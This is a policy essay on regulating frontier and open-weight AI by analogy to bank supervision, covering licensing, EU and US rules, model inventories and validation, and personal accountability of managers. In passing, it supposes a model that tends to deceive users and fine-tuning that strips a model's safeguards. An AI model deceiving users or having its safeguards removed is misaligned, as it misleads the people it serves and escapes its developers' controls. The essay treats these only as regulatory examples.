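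Some risks involve a company as a whole rather than any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. An official with authority over the company could examine all of these risks.

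They object that use-based law comes too late, since a tendency to deceive users would arise in training and the users could do little about it. They also think it covers too much. Under the Texas bill, a small firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. That reading is deliberately extreme, and a court might have rejected it. A narrower definition of a decision would also fix much of the problem, so the example is a stronger objection to the bill's wording than to use-based law in general.

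Much of the case for supervising AI companies rather than individual products relies on a comparison with finance. Drug regulators approve individual products because what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory does not usually make that drug more dangerous. Financial regulators watch the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI to banking because its products change constantly and their safety depends on continuous monitoring.

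This is persuasive for a closed model, which the developer operates every day. An open-weight model is more like the drug. Once A has published the files, nothing that happens inside A can make them more dangerous, although other people can alter them. Supervising the company still makes sense for training, security and the decision to publish, but the argument from continuous operation mostly stops applying once the model is released.

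### Who a company trigger misses

A high spending threshold is meant to exempt start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to catch the right firms because frontier development costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and they count only five to ten American companies that do it. The risk is that a firm could stay below the threshold and still build a model with abilities that cost others far more to develop. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and the purchase of chips, so it does not show that DeepSeek's total spending was small, but followers can often reach a given level of ability for much less than the pioneers paid. California's governor complained in the veto message that a law aimed at the largest models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous, and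 the same objection could be made to a spending threshold.

The choice of financial measure also matters. The draft Great American AI Act, another federal proposal, places its heavier duties on "large frontier developers". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, these developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* points out that the draft's size test could exempt Safe Superintelligence, a prominent laboratory with no revenue. A spending test would avoid that gap, but it would need its own accounting rules, for instance to stop a company from dividing its budget among subsidiaries. Ball's later draft statute defines affiliates broadly enough to help, treating 25% of the voting interests as control. Spending also has an advantage over compute, because auditors already know how to total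 it across a corporate group.

There is a bigger gap in the coverage of makers of derivative models. The table shows how each trigger applies to the five parties, assuming A spends $2 billion a year on AI research and B is a company of 20 people.

| Party | Compute above 10^26 | Use in important decisions, as in the Texas bill | Spending above $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer A | No | Possibly, as developer | Yes |
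| Firm B | No | Possibly, depending on its size | No |
| Host C | No | Possibly, as distributor | Only if it also develops frontier models |
| Bank D | No | Yes, if the replies affect access to loans or their terms | No, if it only uses models |
| User E | No | No | No |

The company trigger covers A, which the compute trigger misses, but it does not cover B, even if B's fine-tuning removes A's safeguards. Only the use trigger covers D, and none of the three covers E.

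Licensing is also difficult to apply to foreign publishers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI. A Chinese developer may well spend more than $1 billion, but if it has no American office, staff or revenue, refusing it an American licence has little effect. The government could instead restrict Americans who use the model, which moves the burden from the publisher to its users. When the Trump administration considered limits on open-weight models in July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter against them. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that most of the industry opposed the idea and that OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, while Anthropic did not sign.

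### Revoking A's licence

Suppose a regulator licenses A anyway, discovers that A falsified its safety tests, and revokes the licence. If A had kept its model closed, the revocation would end the service for every customer. But because A published the weights, the revocation only stops A from distributing the model or releasing another. B's version remains on C's site unless the regulator acts against B or C separately. D can keep drafting letters with it, and E's copy keeps running.

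The threat still has some force beforehand, because A has a reason to be honest about this model if it expects large profits from future ones. But a bank's business depends on keeping its licence, whereas A may publish its weights for free, to win attention or to weaken a competitor that charges. In that case, A could have much less to lose than a bank.

Entry conditions matter more for open models than for banks. A supervisor can license a new bank despite some doubts and intervene later, but a regulator cannot undo the publication of model weights, so it would be wise to demand stronger evidence before approving it.

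### The European rules on open models and modifiers

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider, the company that puts a model on the European market, instead of requiring a licence. It reduces these duties for open models. An ordinary provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

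A provider of a qualifying open-source model is exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models in the Act's systemic-risk category. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models that developers charge for and models whose licences forbid commercial use or restrict companies above a certain number of users. Many models that people call open source would therefore not qualify.

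Openness provides only part of the transparency used to justify the exemption. B can inspect and test A's weights, but cannot learn from them how A tested the model or where its training data came from, which a bank like D would particularly want to know.

The guidelines also say when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For A's model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations. If B fine-tunes all 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens, it uses:

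6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

B used one 50,000th of the compute that would make it a provider. If B cannot find out how much compute A used, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10^23, where 10^23 is the level at which a model is generally first treated as general-purpose. B still falls short of that threshold by a factor of about 800. Someone who merges two models by averaging their weights does almost no training.

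A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification, which seems fair. The Commission acknowledged that few modifiers would reach the threshold at first. The rule spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, but it is based on how much computing power a modification uses rather than its effect, and removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power. California's vetoed bill had a similar weakness. Under its final text, fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

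Someone can fall under the Act because of how they use a model, even if the amount of compute they use would not bring them under it. If D began using B's model to decide who is creditworthy, which the Act classes as high-risk, D could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on much heavier duties. Drafting replies to borrowers is probably not a high-risk use.

The Commission's nearest equivalent to revoking a licence is its power to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For an open model, such an order would affect only the provider's own files.

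### Licensing in practice in the United States

In early December 2026, no US statute required a licence for an AI model. California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI laws, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The federal government had nonetheless begun to decide which models companies could release, and to whom.

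On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and that some critics feared the voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly disclaimed any such requirement. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without a supporting statute.

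Export law provided some of the same power. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July.

OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, the company had not planned any restriction until the White House asked for one. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

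In August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework voluntary in name only. A Lawfare analysis in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also concluded that the government was running a licensing system in practice.

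The description is fair about the power to delay a release. But a bank applying for a licence knows the conditions, has a deadline for the decision and can appeal. AI companies had no published criteria to meet, and Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". Officials may have had good security reasons for acting quickly, but outsiders could not judge whether the government treated the two companies consistently.

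The June measures also depended on the companies' control of their models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because customers reached it through Anthropic's servers. The same measures would work poorly for published weights, because the developer no longer controls access to them and US export rules generally do not cover information that is already public.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in December, would require developers by law to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime in which independent verification organisations do the checking. The paper contrasts it with Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which would also let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

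The MONITOR Act's approach, though also called licensing, is closer to drug approval than to a bank licence, because each model needs its own approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan would see that as a defect. It may be an advantage for open-weight models, since officials cannot prevent anything once the weights are released. The bill would still leave out models below its threshold and foreign publishers who ignore it.

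### The SAFE AI Act and open weights

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes further. Hashim and colleagues report that it would require models to meet government safety standards, place government evaluators inside the companies to test the models, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost at once.

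An open-weight developer could object that these provisions would end the publication of frontier model weights without formally banning it. An official may approve a closed model despite some doubts because it can be halted later, but has good reason to refuse the same model as a download, which cannot be recalled. Liability adds to the problem because each extra download could bring another claim but earns the developer nothing, whereas a closed developer can charge its customers enough to cover its legal risk.

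The point about release is strong for models that are close to dangerous but weak for the rest, which an official would have no reason to block. The point about liability depends on whose model the law considers a derivative to be. If E deliberately uses the model to break into a bank, the harm hardly counts as an unintended action by the model. But suppose B's fine-tuning weakens a safeguard, and the model then deletes a customer's records while working for D. A law that treated B's version as A's model would make A liable for changes it never saw, and a cautious company would probably stop publishing its models. A law that passed responsibility to B after a substantial change would be much easier for A to accept, though B might be too small to pay damages.

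The sponsors defended the bill in more general terms in a November statement on the outline from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs described the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, which is a reasonable answer to the fear of routine vetoes. Maloy argued that companies should be able to show they have done the necessary work before their systems are widely used, and Beyer invited further comments on the text. The statement does not mention open weights or settle who pays for harm done by an altered copy.

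California's legislators faced a similar complaint about SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down their models. They amended the bill so that this duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. Congress could limit halting orders in the same way. Open-weight developers would then not face orders they could not obey, but copies outside their control would keep running.

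## Model inventories and validation

After licensing a bank, supervisors need to know how it makes decisions, many of which depend on models. A large bank may use more than a thousand models to price loans, detect fraud or estimate losses. Model risk management is how a bank controls the harm from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. Its main tools are the inventory, which is the bank's list of its models, and validation, in which people who did not build a model check that it is sound for its intended use.

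American regulators set out these procedures in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

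### A model's life inside a bank

A model inventory begins with a definition of a model, because staff can list only what they recognise as one. The 2011 definition covered methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit-scoring model fits because it turns a borrower's records into a probability of default. A chatbot that drafts letters fits less obviously because its output is text. Like a regulatory perimeter, the definition determines which of the bank's tools are reviewed, so a team that wants to skip a slow review has a reason to say its tool isn't a model.

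The bank then lists its models and ranks them by importance, which supervisors call materiality. A model that prices $20 billion of mortgages needs far more scrutiny than one that predicts how busy a branch will be.

Validation has three parts. Validators assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, its data and the evidence for its assumptions. They monitor the model in use to see whether it still works as products, customers and markets change. In outcomes analysis, they compare its predictions with what happened.

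Suppose a scoring model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of defaulting within a year. Validators expect 30 defaults, and the bank records 48. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is:

√(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 5.4 defaults

The result is more than three standard deviations too high. Either the model underestimates risk, or something like a recession has hit many borrowers at once. The validators have to work out which before the bank recalibrates the model, restricts its use or retires it.

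Validators also need enough independence to report a model's flaws. The 2011 guidance generally called for validators who had no part in building or using the model and no stake in whether it was found valid. The agencies use the broader term "effective challenge" for criticism from informed, objective people with enough influence to get the model changed.

A bank can go through all these steps and still do them badly. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase's validators approved a new value-at-risk model for a set of trades run from London. Value at risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. Staff operated the model by copying data between spreadsheets. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. A rise from 10 to 20 should have counted as 10/15, or 67%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/30, or 33%. The error made the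 trades look much less volatile than they were. The bank lost about $6 billion on them that year.

A correct formula might not have prevented the loss, since the traders chose the positions. But the bank's own investigation found that the validators had noticed the error-prone manual process and approved the model anyway, on a promise that staff would automate it. An inventory entry for that model would have listed an owner, a purpose and a recent validation date.

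### What the US agencies changed in 2026

The law firm comparison in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes the new guidance as shorter and less specific. The main differences are these:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, including some with qualitative inputs | Only "complex" quantitative methods; simple spreadsheet arithmetic, rule-based software, and generative and agentic AI are outside |
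| Inventory | Banks should keep one, covering models in use, in development or recently retired | Keeping one is common industry practice; it covers models in use or in development |
| Materiality | The more a bank depends on models, the more rigorous its procedures | Each model's exposure and purpose determine its materiality |
| Validation | Generally by staff with no stake in the result; a review at least once a year | Rigour matters more than organisational structure; timing varies |
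| Vendor models | The same validation as models built in-house | The same principles, though the vendor may withhold code, data or methods |
| Enforceability | Supervisors used it to assess banks | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

Large banks need model inventories for their own purposes, so few will discard them because the agencies softened the wording. The omission of retired models may matter more, because a supervisor investigating an old lending decision needs to know which model the bank used at the time.

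The scheme for ranking models is clearer than before. A model's materiality depends on its exposure, which is how much of the bank's business relies on its output, and its purpose, which is what the output is used for. Models that help the bank meet regulatory requirements generally rank higher for purpose. The bank weighs materiality alongside the model's inherent risk, which depends on its complexity, assumptions and data. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

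All of this measures importance to the bank. In 2011 the agencies defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from incorrect or misused models, and in 2026 they narrowed this to "adverse financial consequences". A lender that wrongly rejects good applicants harms them but may lose little itself. Consumer protection law still covers those applicants, but the older definition is a better starting point for an AI inventory meant to protect bystanders.

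The agencies accept that a bank may never see the code or training data behind a vendor's model. They still advise the bank to learn what it can about the model's design and development data, and to monitor the results. If the model's weights are open, the bank can at least run any test it likes without asking the vendor.

The largest change is in enforceability. An examiner can no longer criticise a bank simply for departing from the new guidance, though a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act if poor model risk management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The older document was also formally only guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The agencies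 consider the new guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, while Orrick puts the old figure at $1 billion.

Orrick reports complaints that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at small banks. But in an October 2025 submission, the Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group, called the guidance an effective foundation for managing model risk and argued that clarifying it would help banks adopt AI (CBA, 2025).

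### Why the agencies left out generative AI

The agencies explained in a footnote that they excluded generative and agentic models because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, so it applies to a bank's machine-learning credit score but not to its chatbot. In a speech on 1 May, Governor Michelle Bowman added that supervisors had expanded the scope of the old guidance over time (Federal Reserve, 2026). She expected banks' other risk-management practices to support the adoption of generative AI.

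*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) makes a more technical case against applying the old procedures, arguing that risk ratings assume a static model, that a single validation cannot capture a system whose answers vary, and that periodic reviews are too slow. This is somewhat unfair to the 2011 guidance, which called for continuing validation as well as a yearly review. Most language models also do not learn while customers use them, since their weights stay the same until somebody replaces them.

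A more serious difficulty is that nobody can list the questions a chatbot will face. A credit-scoring model receives the same kinds of data every time, and the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. A chatbot can receive any text, and many of its answers can't be checked against a single correct one. A good test score therefore depends heavily on which questions the validators thought to ask. This problem is separate from the statistical limits of testing for rare failures.

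Closed models can also change without the bank's knowledge. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, imagine a hedge fund whose trading depends on a vendor's language model. The vendor upgrades the model and the fund's returns shift, but no alarm goes off because no single part has broken. A fund that ran its own copy of an open-weight model would not have this problem.

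Many banks had stopped treating generative AI as a model before the agencies excluded it from their guidance. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that most had classified Microsoft's Copilot assistant and similar software as productivity tools, which let them skip the validation that the 2011 guidance would have called for. The exclusion legitimized this practice, but Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still manage the risk. In a footnote, the agencies also advise banks to choose suitable controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

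Firms may not do this well unprompted. Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings also reported a formal policy for governing it, though some of the others may have policies they did not mention. Their claim that 88% of finance professionals report no working framework for agentic AI deserves little weight because it is based partly on a self-selected LinkedIn poll.

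According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

US bank examiners already ask about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). In September, state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published the questions, documents and risk tiers that their examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

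On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that adopts the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. The framework, which is not binding on banks, restores the inventory as an option. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's inventory may link each system's permitted uses to its owner, provenance, autonomy and monitoring. Banks may also adapt validation to how quickly a system changes and how much it relies on outside models.

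The OCC improves on the April guidance by suggesting that systems be classified by the consequences of failure and their freedom to act, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The April definition would exclude that agent because it is rule-based, regardless of how much damage it could do.

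### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other regulators have decided that they can bring AI into inventories before they know exactly how to validate it.

Britain's PRA published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect on 17 May 2024. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA expects these banks to keep a comprehensive inventory of their models, sort them into tiers and validate them independently. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so a system that writes letters can count as a model. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based systems that fall outside the definition.

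Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model and applies to insurers as well as banks. It takes effect on 1 May 2027, and Canadian firms have until then to prepare.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed a separate set of guidelines for AI in November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Each institution would keep an up-to-date inventory of its AI and assess each use by its potential impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. Institutions would have 12 months to comply after MAS issued the final text.

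These rules weaken the American argument from novelty. Rapid change is a good reason not to write detailed validation standards that would soon be out of date, but it makes an inventory more necessary, because a bank's systems may change every month. It is not yet known whether the wider definitions reduce harm. Britain's rules have been in force for less than three years, Canada's have not started, and banks can fill in forms about AI mechanically, as they can any other forms.

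### The same form for two models

The five-party example, whose details are invented, shows how an inventory entry changes when the model is open. Bank D has built its own credit-scoring model. To draft replies to borrowers, it also uses Firm B's altered version of Developer A's open-weight model, which runs on Host C's servers. The table applies the same fields to the scoring model, to A's model wherever it runs, and to the version D uses.

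| Field | D's credit-scoring model | A's model, wherever it runs | B's version, as D uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Head of consumer credit | Nobody: A published it, B altered it and others hold copies | Head of customer service |
| Intended use | Estimating default risk on personal loans up to $50,000 | Whatever each user wants | Drafting replies, which staff check before sending |
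| Version | 4.2 | The original and an unknown number of derivatives | B's March release |
| Materiality | High: $2 billion of loans | Unknown | Medium: no lending decisions, but borrowers rely on the replies |
| Known limits | Few self-employed borrowers in the data | Different for each version and use | Sometimes misstates repayment terms |
| Last validation | 12 January, by D's validators | A's tests before release, which do not cover later changes | 20 June, on 500 past enquiries |
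| Retirement | D switches it off | Nobody can withdraw every copy | D stops using it |

In a bank, a model's owner is someone who answers for it and can change or withdraw it. A cannot change or withdraw copies on other people's machines. If A were listed as the owner, a supervisor could use the entry to trace where the model came from, but not to find someone with control over those copies.

The lack of an intended use is a bigger problem, because a model can only be validated for a particular use. A model might be good enough to draft letters but far too unreliable to decide who gets a loan. A could publish a list of recommended uses and forbid others in its licence, but E might never read the list or the licence. A's safety tests are useful, but they cannot validate the model for uses A doesn't know about.

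Exact versions are easier to identify, because anyone can compute a hash of a model file, a short code that depends on the file's entire contents. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so D could use the hash to confirm that a file it had downloaded was the one it tested. But two nearly identical models have unrelated hashes, so a list of hashes would not reveal which derivatives share A's flaws.

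Most of the fields work again inside D because D controls what they record. It chooses the purpose, appoints the owner, pays for the tests and decides when to stop. The version field is still weak because D has to take C's word for it. Promises like C's fall under banks' management of AI suppliers, and US agencies are also revising their guidance on that. The agencies extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

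D's entry would also benefit from a field naming the original model behind B's version, which the entry for the scoring model does not need. Suppose ten banks buy letter-writing tools from ten small firms that all built on A's model. The ten inventories list ten different suppliers, but a flaw in A's model could affect every bank at once. The April guidance describes this kind of risk within one bank, where several models may share assumptions or data. Only a supervisor can see all ten banks' inventories. If every entry named the original model, the supervisor could easily find the shared dependence by comparing them, provided that firms like B record their models' origins accurately.

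### Counting the models on Hugging Face

For open models generally, a supervisor would need something closer to a census. The best evidence on what it would contain comes from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which listed its millionth model in September 2024. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models from the site.

Laufer and colleagues used information from uploaders to link altered models to the models they came from, forming family trees. They then compared the traits of related models, such as licence, language and documentation. Two models altered from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. People who alter a model often change it in similar ways, so a supervisor could not safely assume that the parent's description still fits the altered versions.

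Licences tended to become more permissive from parent model to child model, often in breach of the parent's terms. Uploaders can get the licence right by copying a few words from the parent's page. If they get even that wrong, a regulator should be cautious about trusting their accounts of safety testing. Model descriptions also became shorter from parent to child and relied more on templates and automatically generated text.

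Model documentation already had gaps in 2022. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from that year, the pages on which uploaders to a model-sharing site describe their models. Fewer than half the models on the site had a card, but the models with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads. Uploaders usually filled in the section on training, but fewer than one card in five had anything in the sections on limitations or evaluation, which a validator would probably want to read first. The site has grown considerably since then, so the exact shares may have changed.

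More recent evidence is discouraging. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) studied the site's download history from 2020 to 2025 and found that developers had become less open about their training data. It also described a growing layer of intermediaries who compress and adapt other people's models. Firm B belongs to that layer, as do many individuals with no company behind them.

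Researchers can reconstruct some of the missing records. Fine-tuning often changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative usually remains measurably close to its parent. Horwitz and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, used such regularities to infer relationships that uploaders had not recorded. This method could recover the missing ancestry of a publicly posted file, but not its owner or purpose, and it does not help with a file on E's computer.

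A supervisor could start with the few thousand models that people download most. Validating all 1.86 million would take about 8,500 years of labour, at one working day per model and 220 days a year, but hardly anyone uses most of them, and many are small models that perform a single task. Starting with the most downloaded models would be a sensible way to find widely shared flaws. It would work badly for deliberate misuse, because a model that someone has altered to help with cyberattacks can do harm after a single download, and its maker may never post it on a public site.

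### Public registers as a substitute

Governments have begun to build registers of AI, though neither of the two largest efforts is a census of models.

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system generally has to register it in an EU database before putting it on the market. The entry covers the provider's identity, the system's intended purpose, a basic description of its data and logic, and whether it is still on sale. Most of this information will be public, with exceptions for areas such as policing and migration. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

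These fields resemble those in a bank's inventory and work for the same reason. Each entry is a system that a company sells for a stated purpose, so there is somebody to fill it in. A system for assessing people's creditworthiness would normally appear in the register, but D's letter-drafting tool and A's model by itself probably would not. The form has no specific field for the general-purpose model inside a system, so nobody could tell from the database that ten products share the same model. The Act separately requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but that list covers only the most capable models and leaves out nearly all derivatives.

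China's filing system comes closer to combining an inventory of language models with validation. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard of February 2024, the company had to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers had to be acceptable. A company that built its service on another firm's model had to choose one that was already on file. Products must also display the name and filing number of the model they use, which links each product to its model. The European form has no such link.

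By the end of March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China had listed 346 generative AI services. Officials can manage to examine that many, partly because the system covers so little of what people do with models. It exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home does not have to file. The tests also mostly cover content that Chinese law prohibits, including political content, so a pass is weak evidence that a model would give borrowers correct information or refuse to help with a cyberattack.

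If all five parties in the example were in China, C might have to file before offering B's version to the public as a chatbot. A product that used it would then carry a filing number, and officials could order C to withdraw the service. A and B could probably publish their weights without filing if they offered no service themselves. A register of cleared open-weight models could still help D choose one but would need a procedure for new versions, because B could get one file cleared and then upload an altered one.

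## Fit-and-proper tests and senior managers' responsibility

Each model in a bank's inventory has a named owner. British regulators apply the same idea to the bank as a whole. They assess the people who will run it, and can later fine managers personally for failures in their part of the business. An AI regulator could treat a frontier developer's executives much the same way. The approach seems much harder to apply to people who alter and publish models without an employer.

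### What regulators check, and when

The FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* lists three main considerations: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. Evidence on honesty includes criminal convictions, disciplinary findings and whether the person has been candid with officials. Competence depends on the job, so an excellent head of lending might be unfit to run the technology department. Financial soundness is mostly about bankruptcy and unpaid court debts, and managers do not have to be rich to meet the standard. The FCA presumably looks at these debts because a manager in financial trouble has more reason to steal or take a bribe.

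Saunders' *Will I pass the Fit and Proper test?*, a law firm's guide, explains that an employer must satisfy itself that a candidate is fit before it applies for approval. The regulator then has three months to decide. The FCA met that deadline for 99.7% of applications and the PRA for 100%, according to quarterly figures the FCA cited in April 2026. Farrer & Co's *Fit and proper* adds that the employer must consider at least once a year whether the regulator has grounds to withdraw approval, and should reassess anyone who changes roles.

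A candidate cannot take the job if the regulator refuses approval. To refuse someone, the regulator has to issue a warning notice and then a decision notice, and the candidate can challenge this at a tribunal. Firms often withdraw an application when they expect a refusal, so the number of formal refusals understates how many people the test keeps out. Regulators can also approve someone for a limited time or with conditions, but HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) says they seldom do, partly because this requires the same formal notices, which carry a stigma.

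### Named responsibility in Britain

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish individual bankers. Important decisions had passed through committees, so an executive could plausibly blame someone else for a failure. In 2013 a parliamentary commission recommended that banks assign each important responsibility to a named person. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed in 2016, first for banks and later for most other financial firms. It divides staff into three groups, and in October 2026 the regulators proposed lighter rules for each.

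| Group | Who checks them | Proposed change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior managers, such as the chief executive | The firm, then the regulator, before appointment | For some roles, the firm would check and simply notify the regulator |
| Certified staff, who could do significant harm to the firm or its customers | The firm, every year | No formal certificate, though the firm would still have to check that they are suitable |
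| Most other employees | No official test, but basic conduct rules apply | Firms would report disciplinary cases only if they ended in a final written warning or dismissal |

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. The regulators also prescribe responsibilities that a firm must assign to somebody. The Bank of England explains that one of these is the firm's compliance with the rules on outsourcing.

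If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager who was responsible for the relevant activity. The regulator must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they acted reasonably, but dropped the requirement before it took effect. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the rules.

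The regulator can fine managers, censure them publicly or ban them from the industry. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail also commits a criminal offence punishable by up to seven years in prison, though prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone with it.

### TSB's computer migration

The clearest example of personal responsibility for technology is the PRA's 2023 case against Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB. TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's system. It hired Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, to build and run it, and SABIS relied on its own suppliers. Abarca was responsible for managing the migration and for TSB's relationship with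 SABIS.

TSB moved most of its services over one weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) reports that the disruption affected 1.9 million of TSB's about 5.2 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve.

The PRA criticised Abarca for the evidence he accepted, though it did not expect him to have found the software faults himself. TSB had switched on a few services early, and each had run into problems, but he did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest. About two weeks before the migration, SABIS wrote that it was confident the system would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter referred to assurances from SABIS's suppliers that contained caveats or had not yet arrived. The PRA called these assurances, to some extent,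 "statements of good intention or expectation". Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. In the memo that recommended going ahead, he wrote one paragraph saying that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter, which the board never saw.

The PRA found that he had broken the conduct rule on reasonable steps, and that his behaviour "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. It set the fine at 15% of his income in the previous tax year and took off 30% because he settled early:

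15% × £777,356.86 ≈ £116,600

£116,600 × 0.7 = £81,620

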